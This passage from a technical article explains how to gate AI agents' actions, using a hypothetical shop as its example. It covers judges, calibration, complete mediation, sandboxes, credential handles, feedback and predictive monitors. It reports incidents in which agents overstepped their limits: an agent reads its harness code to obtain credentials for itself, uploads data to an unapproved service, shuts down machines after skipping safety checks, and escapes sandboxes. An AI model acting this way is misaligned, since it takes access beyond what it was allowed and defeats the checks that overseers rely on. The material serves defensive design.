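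Ordinary code could check the addresses in the second case. The judge is useful for recognising that an email contains unreleased results, which an agent might paraphrase or put in an attachment.

Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat warns that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model. She recommends reviewing verdicts in dry run mode, which logs each one without blocking anything, before enforcing them. The judge has access only to the conversation, the agent's instructions and the rules, so the finance team has to put the earnings date in the instructions.

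Google Cloud's semantic governance system doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which a model delivers piece by piece as it writes them. *Configure semantic governance policies* says a streamed call produces either no verdict or an error, and tells operators to turn streaming off.

R3 suits this kind of judge much better than R2. One of Google's sample rules forbids automated refunds above $75, but code can make that comparison exactly, without a model. In a sample log entry from Google Cloud, judging one refund call used 1,859 tokens. Like ACS and Cedar, the judge would also have to get the day's refund total from elsewhere.

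Like Progent, the check on the user's request relies on the user being honest, so it wouldn't stop an inflated refund that the shop's customer asked for. The shop can switch this check off and have the judge apply only the rules.

### Misses and false blocks

A judge has a miss rate, the share of violations it lets through, and a false-block rate, the share of permitted actions it stops. Google Cloud's documentation doesn't give either rate for its judge.

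Many judges return a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the gate blocks. Suppose the shop collects 100 emails that break R3 and 100 that comply with it, and a judge scores each from 0 to 1. The results might look like this:

| Block at a score of at least | Violations missed | Permitted emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 2% |

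Lowering the threshold catches more violations but stops more legitimate email. Plotting the two rates for every threshold gives the judge's ROC curve. Google's judge returns only "allow" or "deny", so it gives a single point on such a curve. An operator can try to move that point by rewording the rule.

### Why wrappers run into a limit

Developers often try to improve a judge by adding steps around it, such as a second prompt or a vote over several answers. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to show how much this can achieve. Let *I* be the information available to the gate before it decides, and *β* the highest acceptable miss rate. Then roc<sub>*I*</sub>(*β*) is the lowest possible false-block rate among all rules that use only *I* and have a miss rate of at most *β*.

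For example, suppose the gate can only tell which of three groups an email belongs to. The last column divides the share of violations in the group by the share of permitted emails.

| What the email contains | Share of violations | Share of permitted emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A figure from an account | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| A general description of a customer | 35% | 18% | 1.9 |
| Nothing about a customer | 5% | 80% | 0.06 |

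The best rule blocks the groups in order of this ratio, because that catches the most violations for each permitted email it stops. Blocking only the first group misses 40% of violations and stops 2% of permitted emails. Blocking the first two misses 5% and stops 20%. The gate can also block the first group and a random half of the second, which misses 22.5% and stops 11%.

A wrapper that receives the same three groups can only vary how often it blocks each one. To miss no more than 5% of violations, it must block at least 20% of permitted emails, however many times it queries the judge.

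The gate needs more information to do better. If its input also showed whether a description came from an account record or a public product review, it could block the first kind and allow the second. Extra information never makes the best curve worse, but it improves the curve only if it helps separate violations from permitted actions at the chosen miss rate.

This limit depends on what counts as the information. A wrapper that receives only a judge's score can't recover anything the judge overlooked in the email. But a stronger model that reads the same email may notice more and come closer to the best curve for the full text, so the theorem doesn't rule out getting better results by replacing the shop's current judge.

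A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of violations and wrongly block 10% of permitted emails, and the gate blocks an email whenever either judge flags it. If their errors are independent, the gate misses 1% of violations and wrongly blocks 19% of permitted emails. If both judges always make the same mistakes, both rates stay at 10%.

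### How errors add up over a run

A judge with a low error rate per action can still be likely to miss a violation over a whole run. If the judge misses each violation independently with probability *β*, the chance that at least one of *H* violating proposals gets through is 1 − (1 − *β*)<sup>*H*</sup>. With a miss rate of 5% and 20 violating proposals, this is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%.

Most agents propose far fewer violations. If each of 20 steps has a 10% chance of breaking the rule, and the judge misses 5% of violations, the chance of a missed violation is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 per step. The chance of at least one missed violation in the run is 1 − 0.995<sup>20</sup>, or 9.5%.

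False blocks add up in the same way. If the judge wrongly blocks 10% of permitted actions, it interrupts 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%, of 20-step runs in which the agent does nothing wrong. To leave 90% of those runs uninterrupted, it would have to wrongly block no more than about 0.5% of permitted actions.

These calculations assume that the error rate is the same at every step, that errors at different steps are independent, and that the agent's proposals don't depend on earlier verdicts. Without these assumptions, a 5% miss rate on each of 20 violating proposals could mean anywhere from a 5% to a 100% chance that at least one gets through.

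If the agent proposed the same forbidden email 20 times and the judge always gave it the same verdict, the chance of the email getting through at least once would be 5%. If each verdict were independent, the chance would be 64%, so Google's warning that verdicts may vary matters most for an agent that retries. An agent that rewords the email after each block could have a higher or lower chance than either figure, and Ray's experiments with a live agent confirm that blocking changes what the agent does next.

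The shop can reduce errors by sending fewer actions to the judge. A typical refund might involve four tool calls: verifying the customer, opening the account, paying the refund and sending a confirmation email. With a false-block rate of 10%, the judge interrupts 34% of compliant runs if it checks all four calls, but only 10% if it checks just the email. Google's system lets an administrator attach a rule to a single tool, although the check on the user's request still covers every call unless the administrator switches it off.

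### Choosing a threshold from known violations

Conformal calibration sets a threshold that keeps the miss rate below a target. Suppose the shop has 99 emails that broke R3 and wants to miss at most 5% of future violations.

1. The judge scores all 99 emails, and the shop sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
2. The shop sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score.
3. From then on, the gate blocks every email with that score or a higher one.

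The next violation's score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among the other 99 scores. The gate misses the violation only if its score is below the fifth-lowest of those 99, which covers five positions. The chance of a miss is therefore at most 5%, even if the judge is poor.

With *n* known violations and a target of *α*, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where *k* is *α*(*n* + 1) rounded down. If *k* is zero, there is no safe threshold and the gate has to block everything. For a 5% target, this happens with fewer than 19 known violations.

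The guarantee depends on future violations resembling the collected ones. The exact condition is exchangeability, meaning that the order of the violations carries no information. It would fail if the shop collected its examples from careless drafts and later faced a customer who had worked out how to disguise a request. Anyone who can write text that a judge reads may be able to manipulate its verdict.

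Even when the condition holds, the 5% is an average over the possible sets of examples, so a shop that happens to have a poor set may miss more than 5%. The method also gives no guarantee about false blocks.

A guarantee for a whole run takes more data than a guarantee for a single step. If a run has up to 20 steps and the shop wants at most a 5% chance that any violation gets through, it can divide the target by 20 and calibrate each step to 0.25%. The errors don't have to be independent, but the calibration needs at least 399 known violations. Ray shows that a developer can avoid the division by calibrating on complete runs, provided future runs are exchangeable with the collected ones.

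### Ray's test of 23 judges

Ray tested 23 judges, including open models, closed models and models built specifically as guards. Each scored the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were goals an attacker might pursue. The judges received only these short instructions, without the context of a tool call or conversation.

Ray used AUC, the area under the trade-off curve, to measure how well each judge separated the two groups. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted item, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858.

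Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, scored 0.813. No other judge was significantly better after correction for the number of comparisons. But the study could typically detect only differences of about 0.10 or more, so it doesn't show that the judges were equally good or that they had reached a ceiling.

To test conformal calibration, Ray repeatedly split the items in half, set the threshold on one half and measured errors on the other. With a target of 5% missed violations, every judge ended up blocking everything. The sample size alone may explain this result. Half of the 35 violations is 17 or 18, and the standard rule needs at least 19 for a 5% target. If Ray used that rule, even a perfect judge would have had to block everything.

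The result at a 10% target is more informative about the judges, because the standard rule needs only nine violations at that target. Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted items (uncertainty range 66% to 90%). At a 20% target, it missed about 14% of violations, but the uncertainty range reached 26%, so the data couldn't confirm that it met the target.

A judge that performed like this at the shop would stop roughly four in five legitimate emails, making it useless as a gate even though its AUC of 0.813 sounds respectable. The AUC averages over the whole curve, but the shop has to operate at one point on it. Ray therefore recommends stating the target as a pair of rates, such as at most 10% false blocks and at most 5% misses.

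These rates probably don't apply to a judge that reads complete tool calls. An instruction to send money to an account may be harmless if the user wrote it and an attack if it was hidden in a document, and the instruction alone doesn't show where it came from.

### Recognising who gave the instruction

In a separate experiment, Ray tested whether judges' risk scores depend on who gave an instruction. The experiment used the final tool call from each of 123 AgentDojo task plans, in two versions with identical action and wording. The instruction came from the user in the first version and from an untrusted tool result in the second. A judge should give the second version a higher risk score.

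| Size of the judge | Share of pairs scored in the right order |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.500 |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.561 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.967 |

Ties count as half, so a judge that ignored the source would score 0.5. The smallest judge did no better than that, the 3-billion-parameter judge did only slightly better, and the largest was right almost every time. Three models are too few to say how much of the difference is due to size, but the result shows that putting the source in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a judge will use it.

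The experiment also made the source explicit and changed nothing else. In a real conversation, the judge may have to recognize that a sentence in a long support ticket is an instruction, so a score of 0.967 doesn't mean it would catch 97% of prompt injections.

All three of these judges are small by current standards. The closest evidence on a stronger judge comes from Li and colleagues' comparison for VIGIL, in which Claude Opus 4.6 missed a third of the violations. It raised far fewer false alarms than Gemma-2-9B, but it also had much more context. A shop that wanted to miss only 5% of violations would have to accept more false alarms.

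### When the reasons and the verdict disagree

Some judges write out their reasons before giving a verdict. This should make their decisions easier to check, but the verdict doesn't always follow from the reasons. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two failures. In under-enforcement, the judge describes a harmful risk but declares the text safe. In over-enforcement, its reasons support allowing the text, but it declares the text unsafe.

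At the shop, a judge might write "This email reveals that the customer had an operation" and then return "allow". The gate acts only on the verdict, so the email goes out.

To detect these failures, the researchers use evaluator models to score whether the judge's reasons apply the written policy correctly and whether its verdict follows from those reasons. A weighted average of the two scores gives a consistency score. Judges were less accurate on texts where this score was low.

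ConsisGuard trains a judge to be more consistent in two stages. In the first, a teacher model receives the policy, a text and the correct verdict, and writes reasons that connect them. Software discards examples with low consistency scores, and the judge learns from the rest. The second stage works on the judge's activations, identifying the parts of the judge that contribute most to writing the reasons and to choosing the verdict. It then trains the judge to keep the relationship between these parts close to the one found in consistent examples.

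The researchers measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of violations caught. A 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 69.9 to 81.6 on tests of harmful requests and from 68.1 to 81.7 on harmful responses. Most of the gain came from the first stage, since the model scored 81.1 and 80.8 without the second.

Larger general models that reasoned step by step but didn't have this training scored lower on the harmful requests (77.2 for GPT-4o and 72.4 for o1-preview). Both models are now old, so these scores are weak evidence of how a current frontier model would compare.

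A more consistent judge can also be less accurate. When the researchers replaced the second stage with DPO, a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the judge became slightly more consistent but less accurate, with an F1 of 80.7 on harmful requests. A judge that misreads an email can still give reasons that fit the misreading and reach a verdict that follows from them.

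All of these tests concern text moderation, and Wang and colleagues leave agents to future work. They also note that people should check more of the consistency scores, because models produced them.

A shop can look for such contradictions without retraining its judge. Google's system logs a reason with every verdict, so a second model could read the reason without the verdict, infer which verdict it supports, and flag any mismatch. A short delay does little harm to email, so the gate could wait for this comparison and refer mismatches to an employee. The second model would make mistakes too, and it would miss an email that the judge had misread if the judge's reason matched its verdict.

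## Making sure every action passes through the check

Suppose the judge correctly blocks an email to the supplier that mentions Ann's operation. The agent also has a tool for running small programs, which it normally uses to add up orders. It could use that tool to post the same text to the supplier's web form. The judge would not receive the text, because the gate is only in front of `send_email`.

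Here the shop does not meet the requirement of complete mediation, that every action with an outside effect passes through the check. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, stated this requirement for access to data: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority."

### The reference monitor

The problem is older than language models. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the researchers it hired proposed a reference monitor, a component that authorises every access. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* separates the monitor from the specification it enforces, much as a host is separate from its policy. An ideal reference monitor meets three requirements:

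- It is always invoked. At the shop, no refund leaves without a verdict, whichever tool or program starts the payment.
- It is tamper-proof. The agent can't change the gate's code, its rules or its record of the day's refunds.
- It is small enough to verify. Somebody can read the whole gate and establish that it does what it should.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, argued that designers have to build security in from the start, because a system that lacks one necessary control isn't secure. He also doubted the value of hiring people to break in. Every known attempt had succeeded, but a failed one would have shown only that the attackers had found no flaw. The same caution applies when a company's testers can't get past its runtime check.

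A gate can miss actions by starting too late. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three reported vulnerabilities in Claude Code, its coding agent, which asks users whether they trust a folder before working in it. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the folder's settings and ran a command from them before asking. Anthropic fixed all three by postponing such steps until the user has answered.

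The second requirement is hard to meet if the gate and the agent's code share a machine. Mehta (2026), in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, describes an example from Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. In an early test with no attacker involved, the agent's access to GitHub expired. The harness was supposed to renew it, but the agent read the harness's source code, worked out the login procedure, got a researcher to complete it and saved the new credentials for itself. Mehta points out that although a check in this position can inspect commands, the agent can read the check and then modify it, stop it or bypass it.

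On the third requirement, Anthropic found that the parts it had written itself were the weakest. The widely used isolation software in its products held up, but a custom network proxy failed. The shop should therefore write as little of the enforcement layer as it can.

### One permitted call, many actions

A gate on tool calls usually has a rule for each named tool. This works for `pay_refund`, where one call makes one payment. It works badly for a tool that runs code:

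```
run_code("""
for order in kettle_orders:
    payments.refund(order.customer, 250)
""")
```

If 300 people bought the kettle, this single call pays out 300 refunds that each break R2, for a total of $75,000. The gate receives the name `run_code` and a piece of text, so the rule for `pay_refund` never applies.

The gate can't reliably catch refunds by searching a program's text for `payments.refund`, because a program can issue one in too many other ways. No analysis can predict what every possible program will do, for the same reason that no tool can analyse all of Ray's two-counter rules. Forbidding `run_code` would solve the problem but would make the agent less useful.

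Some tools can run arbitrary code even though they don't appear to. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Git, whose options and configuration files can start other programs or send data to new destinations. A wrapper that blocks one obvious option therefore leaves many others available. Zhang's system instead offers a fixed set of Git operations, such as showing changes or pushing them to a preconfigured destination, and accepts no free-form arguments.

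Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the policy engine and could skip the call, from enforced compliance, where no action runs without that call. They concede that an agent able to write code might bypass enforced compliance too, for instance by writing a function that sends email directly. They therefore call full interception "an architectural assumption, not a proven invariant."

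In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) offer a proof for a gate that controls robots. Commands reach the robot through exactly one channel, and that channel forwards nothing that fails the admission check or the policy check, so no command can reach the robot without approval. The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption of a single channel, and a tool like `run_code` can open a second one.

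They also searched the logs of 240,000 simulated decisions, a sixth of them made under their own design, and found no request under that design that had skipped the checks. But the gate wrote those logs, so an action that bypassed it might have left no entry. In the same simulations, the gate intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. It presumably checked the rest and wrongly allowed them, so complete mediation doesn't guarantee correct verdicts.

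Microsoft recently closed a gap of this kind in its own agent, where an action blocked in one tool was still available through another channel. It suggests checking, for any control, whether the agent could produce the same effect some other way. For the shop, this means starting from effects, such as money or an account record leaving, and looking for every route to each one, because a list of tools will miss some routes.

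### Separating the agent's code from the gate

Four measures help to close the other routes. None of them evaluates R1 or R2.

| Measure | What it guarantees if it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process | The agent's code can't alter the gate's memory | Files and connections that both can use |
| Sandbox | The code can reach only the files and services that someone has opened to it | Damage to those files and misuse of those services |
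| Network allowlist | Connections go only to listed addresses | Everything the listed services can do |
| Credentials held by the gate | The code can't log in to a service by itself | Wrong requests that the gate approves |

A sandbox is an enclosed environment for running programs, and some are stronger than others. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes a light version, a dedicated process with restricted access to files and the network. Containers isolate programs more thoroughly but share the operating system's core, the kernel, with everything else on the machine. After the GitHub incident, Microsoft chose small virtual machines for Azure SRE Agent, each with its own kernel. The agent can install packages and start programs inside its virtual machine. The policy, the credentials and the software that drives the agent are outside, behind a narrow interface.

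Anthropic uses a different sandbox for each product. Claude Cowork, which is meant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has shared. A compromised agent could still ruin any file in those folders. The isolation also prevents the customer's security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits this is not the same as live monitoring.

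The best measurement of a sandbox's effect is the drop in permission requests. Claude Code originally asked for permission before every write, command or network connection, and users approved about 93% of these requests. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland of Cursor, which also makes a coding agent, observe in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that people stop inspecting approvals carefully as they accumulate. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that allows writing only in the project folder and denies network access by default, the number of requests fell by 84%. This shows that a fixed boundary can replace many approvals, but it doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented, and neither company gives a figure for that.

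Sandboxes also fail. Anthropic says it has seen Claude models escape one to complete a task, so a developer shouldn't be certain that a boundary will hold just because it held in earlier tests.

### Network limits and credentials

Azure SRE Agent once had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the internet and uploaded the picture. The picture was a test image, but it could have contained customer data. The prompt had told the agent not to do such things, but nothing on the network blocked the upload. Microsoft now blocks every outgoing connection that isn't on an approved list.

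An allowlist may permit more than its author intended. Claude Cowork has to reach Anthropic's servers, so their address was on its allowlist. Someone outside the company showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to those servers, but into an attacker's account. The proxy checked the destination and let the upload through. Anthropic concluded that putting an address on the list grants access to every function available at that address. Its new proxy also checks whose account a request uses.

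The shop has the same problem with its email provider. If `run_code` can connect to the provider to look up delivery times, it may also be able to send mail.

Network limits are still worth having because they work even when the model treats a harmful request as legitimate. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with instructions to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so defences designed to detect departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Blocking either the connection or access to the credentials file would have stopped the transfer.

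The strongest measure for the shop is probably to keep the payment service's credentials away from the agent. Microsoft stores the real credentials outside the virtual machine. When a program inside asks to log in, it receives a handle, a string that is useless by itself. A proxy exchanges the handle for a short-lived credential as the request leaves. Each handle works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation.

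With this design, a $120 refund would go as follows.

1. The agent calls `pay_refund` for customer 4417.
2. The gate checks R1 and R2 and creates a handle for a payment of $120 to that customer.
3. The proxy confirms that the outgoing request matches the handle, adds the credential and forwards the request.
4. The handle expires.

The program that refunds 300 kettles now fails because it has no handles. The shop has complete mediation for refunds without analysing any code. This works only if each handle specifies the customer and the amount. With a general handle for "payments", the program could pay $250 after the gate approved $120.

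Handles don't protect secrets that arrive as ordinary data. Azure SRE Agent found a password in a customer's files, quoted it in a report and saved it to its memory with a note never to use it. This left copies of the password in two places where nobody would think to replace it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes recognised secrets from tool results before the model reads them.

### Building the check into the runtime

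The shop could add these measures to an existing agent one at a time, whereas Agent libOS is an attempt to build mediation into the software that runs the agent. It treats an agent like a program in an operating system and puts the check at the primitive, the function that directly accesses a file, a payment service or another resource. All tools that use the resource go through the same primitive, so the check covers them however many there are.

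An operation must meet several requirements, including permission for the resource, a task that allows the operation, approval by a policy or a person, and enough remaining budget. None of these can replace another. For example, an employee's approval doesn't let an agent pay refunds if the agent lacks permission to do so. Outgoing data must also pass a label check.

The agent can also write its own tools. These run in a restricted environment and are meant to affect anything outside it only by calling the same primitives. At the shop, the agent could write a tool called `refund_batch`, but each payment in the batch would still need its own authorisation.

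Zhang tested the system on 33 tasks with scripted actions. The system carried out 119 effects, all of them authorised, and did not deny any that were permitted. Three deliberately simple alternatives, such as a wrapper that asks for confirmation, each let 20 unauthorised effects through on the same tasks.

These results show that the checks work on the cases Zhang wrote. They are weak evidence about how the checks would handle a model that looks for unexpected routes, because no model chose the actions. The tasks also may not test every check. When Zhang switched off approval at the primitives, there were still no unauthorised effects, so either other checks prevented them or no task depended on that approval.

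Zhang also ran one model through 12 longer workflows, and in all 12 it stayed within its authority and finished the task. Even if these were a random sample of ordinary work, 12 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%.

Agent libOS meets the first requirement of a reference monitor with one documented exception, a read-only Git inspection that runs before the usual authorisation. It falls further short of the third requirement, because its guarantees rely on the Python interpreter, the database, the operating system and every connected service's software, which is far more code than anyone could verify by reading. Zhang doesn't claim the system is a secure sandbox, and recommends running risky components in containers or virtual machines.

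### What happens beyond the gate

A gate checks a request as it passes through and may never receive confirmation of what the request did. Suppose the shop's connection breaks just after the gate sends a $120 refund. If the shop retries, the customer may get $240. If it assumes the payment failed but the refund went through, R2's total will be too low.

Agent libOS records each operation before sending it. If the result doesn't come back, it marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't automatically resend the operation. If it can't measure what an operation used, it counts it as having used the maximum. Under this approach, the shop would keep the $120 reserved under R2 until the payment service confirms what happened.

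An action can also pass through the right channels and still be wrong. Azure SRE Agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent remembered a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. It had the authority to do so, so neither the network limits nor the credential handling stopped it. Microsoft now requires a person to approve every change to a production system, and blocks deletions.

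The system cannot control what recipients do with data once they have it. Zhang excludes a trusted recipient's later actions from the system's guarantees. For example, the shop's gate could correctly allow Ann's complaint about the kettle to go to the supplier, with the mention of the operation removed, and the supplier could then publish the complaint on a website.

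## Choosing when and how to intervene

A gate that finds a violation still has to respond to it. For example, R2 forbids the $50 lamp refund because customer 4417 has already received $180 today. The shop could respond in any of these ways.

| Response | What happens to the $50 refund | When it suits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block without a reason | The agent learns only that the call didn't run | Someone may be probing the rule | An error that the agent can't mistake for success |
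| Block with a reason | The agent learns that $20 of today's allowance is left | An honest agent could find a permitted way to finish | A reason that is safe to disclose |
| Replace the action | The gate schedules the refund for tomorrow | One substitute fits nearly every case | A safe substitute that someone has chosen in advance |
| Ask a person | An employee approves or refuses it | The rule has legitimate exceptions | A reviewer with enough time and evidence |
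| Pause the run | The agent stops until someone has looked at the trace | The whole run seems to have gone wrong, for example after a fifth attempt | A saved state from which the run can resume |
| Undo | The shop takes the money back | The shop finds the violation only after paying | An action that the shop can reverse |

Undoing an action is the least dependable of these. The shop can cancel store credit until the customer spends it, but recovering a bank transfer may take the customer's cooperation, and nobody can unsend an email about Ann's operation. Even a successful reversal only limits the damage, because the day's refunds will already have passed $200.

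### What the agent does with a reason

If the gate explains that $20 is left, the agent might offer $20 now and $30 tomorrow. It might also try store credit or the customer's guest account, the two gaps in R2 described earlier. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a denial. The shop should therefore write an explanation that covers the forbidden effect, for example "no more than $20 in further compensation of any kind today", and suggests a permitted next step.

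Telling an agent why its action was blocked can also help an attacker. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes a year of exercises in which the company's testers attacked deployed agents. For many of their most damaging attacks, the testers first had to find out details of how the system worked, often just by asking. If a judge blocks an email, the shop could log the full reason for its staff and give the agent a shorter one.

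*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving the agent feedback works better than ending the run. Its guard model, TS-Guard, reads the trace and the proposed call and writes a short analysis. It then judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack, and how safe the call is. If the call looks unsafe, the harness adds TS-Guard's output to the agent's prompt before the call runs, and the agent reconsiders. The table shows results on AgentDojo.

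| Agent | Response to a warning | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No guard | 56.16% | 26.87% |
| GPT-4o | End the run | 0.95% | 20.79% |
| GPT-4o | Return feedback | 1.16% | 42.78% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No guard | 17.59% | 42.57% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | End the run | 1.05% | 36.46% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Return feedback | 1.79% | 42.72% |

Both responses stopped nearly all the attacks, but agents that received feedback completed more of their users' tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the version that ended the run also filtered inputs with a second classifier.

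The content of the feedback mattered too. On ASB, the other benchmark used to test Progent, 86.5% of attacks on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded without a guard. This fell to 26.0% when the agent received only a safety rating and to 7.0% when it received TS-Guard's full output. Mou and colleagues warn that agents sometimes do not account for the feedback, so the gate still has to check the revised call.

Feedback also makes false alarms less disruptive, since the agent may only have to revise a wrongly flagged call instead of abandoning the task. This matters because guards raise many false alarms. On recorded AgentDojo calls, GPT-4o caught every unsafe call, but its accuracy implies that it also flagged about 62% of the safe ones. TS-Guard caught 89% of the unsafe calls and, by the same calculation, flagged about 7% of the safe ones.

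*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIAD, a system whose guard has an explicit verdict for plans that are only partly unsafe. An agent's plan would be partly unsafe if, for example, it both addressed a customer's real complaint about a kettle and followed an instruction hidden in the same ticket to email the customer's account to a stranger.

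1. The agent writes a plan and proposes a tool call.
2. The guard returns "proceed", "update" or "refuse", with written feedback.
3. After "proceed", the call runs. After "refuse", the agent declines the task and the run ends.
4. After "update", the agent revises its plan using the feedback, here by dropping the email and keeping the refund. The guard then checks the new plan.
5. If three attempts don't produce an acceptable plan, the run ends without the call.

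ECLoop does the opposite at step 5 and lets an edit through after holding it three times. TRIAD seldom reached its limit. Of 1,885 "update" verdicts, 93.4% led to "proceed" or "refuse" after one revision, and 2.5% used up all the attempts.

Sun and colleagues trained the guard, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 5,288 agent runs and tested it on ASB with four agents. Under attacks hidden in tool results, it cut the average attack success rate from 69.0% to 7.8% and raised the share of user tasks completed from 41.5% to 72.7%. Without this training, the same model stopped slightly more attacks (5.4% succeeded), but the agents completed only 26.5% of tasks because it too often directed them to refuse. GPT-5.1's task completion rose much less than average with TRIAD, from 70.4% to 72.8%, though its attack success rate fell from 27.4% to 11.4%.

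TRIAD also did much better than ToolSafe in this comparison, with task completion of 61.6% against 16.0% when Qwen3-32B was the agent. The comparison may understate what ToolSafe can do, because Sun and colleagues describe its feedback as mainly a generic hint to try safer tools, whereas Mou and colleagues got their best results by returning the guard's full analysis. TRIAD's extra guard calls and revisions also slow the agent down.

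### Intervening before a violation

A gate can't enforce R4, but a predictive monitor may help by estimating the run's risk of a bad outcome before it is too late to intervene. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) builds such a monitor from records of past runs.

1. A developer chooses yes-or-no facts that describe the state of a run, such as "refund paid", "confirmation sent" and "conversation closed", and marks some combinations as unsafe.
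2. Software turns past runs into sequences of these states and counts how often each state follows another. This gives a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.
3. From the chain, it calculates the probability that a run in a given state will never reach an unsafe one.
4. During a new run, the monitor intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold *θ*.

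Suppose that in 80% of past runs, the agent sent the confirmation right after a refund, and in 10% it closed the conversation without sending one. In the other 10%, the customer raised a second complaint, and the agent then sent the confirmation only half the time. The probability of staying safe is 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85. This is below *θ* = 0.9, so the monitor would intervene, perhaps by reminding the agent.

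ProbGuard measured the warning time in seven driving-simulator scenarios in which conventional driving software controlled the car, and measured false alarms separately, on safe drives.

| Threshold *θ* | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

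The monitor warned before every violation, but at the only threshold without false alarms, the warning came less than a second before the violation in three of the seven scenarios. The 38.66-second figure came from a setting that also flagged every safe drive.

The response to a monitor's warning affects both safety and task completion. Without the monitor, a simulated household robot run by GPT-4o-mini became unsafe in 40.6% of runs and completed the task in 59.4%. With *θ* = 0.9, stopping the robot at each warning cut unsafe runs to 2.6%, but only 10.4% completed the task. Sending the model a reminder instead left 14.1% of runs unsafe, and 47.7% completed the task. A reminder triggered by a false alarm does little harm, so the shop could set a strict threshold for reminders and a looser one for stopping the run.

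The predictions can be wrong if the chosen facts leave out something relevant or if there is too little data. If the agent mostly forgets confirmations when the customer is angry and no fact records anger, the estimate will be wrong for both angry and calm customers. ProbGuard used 30 recorded runs per task, but its statistical guarantee requires more, including at least 530 for the household robot.

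In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) predict violations without using past runs. The developer writes each rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A model labels the events in each step, and ordinary code updates the rule to show what remains to be done. After a refund, for example, what remains of R4 is "eventually confirm this refund, and keep confirming later ones".

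To look ahead, the monitor has the agent's model write several possible continuations of up to three steps and counts how many break a rule. If the share is too high, it intervenes in one of three ways:

- It samples five alternative outputs and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds the unfinished part of the rule to the prompt.
- It takes the next action from a copy of the model that has instructions only to follow the rules, not to finish the task.

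In three simulated environments, with 40 runs per method, at least one of these methods reduced violations for every agent without a significant loss in task performance. None worked best everywhere, so the shop would have to test all three methods.

The warning can come at most three steps ahead, and the sampled continuations don't include real tool results. For example, the agent might plan to quote a payment reference that the payment service then fails to return. R4 also needs a definite deadline here, such as "confirm before closing the conversation". Without one, no finite continuation breaks it, and the predicted risk is always zero.

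Detection also improved when language models only labelled events and code applied the rule. Small models used this way did better than the largest models judging whole traces alone. Models that judged whole traces became less accurate as related events moved further apart, and smaller ones started to struggle at a gap of about 10 steps, even with a simple rule.

### Asking a person

A reviewer can judge the lamp refund only if the screen shows what makes it a violation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of approval screen, which might look like this at the shop:

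- A conventional screen asks, "Allow pay_refund?"
- A second adds the arguments, customer 4417 and $50.
- A third adds R2 and a log of the day's events in order of time.
- The last presents the same facts by their combined effect: "With this refund, customer 4417 will have received $230 today, $30 over the limit."

Many current products show much less than the last of these. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most commercial approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, which may reveal little about the command's effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

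Microsoft recommends splitting compound actions into their parts and writing the summary from the tool calls, because a compromised agent could describe its own request misleadingly. The screen should also show whether the shop can reverse the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests for permission prompts in general.

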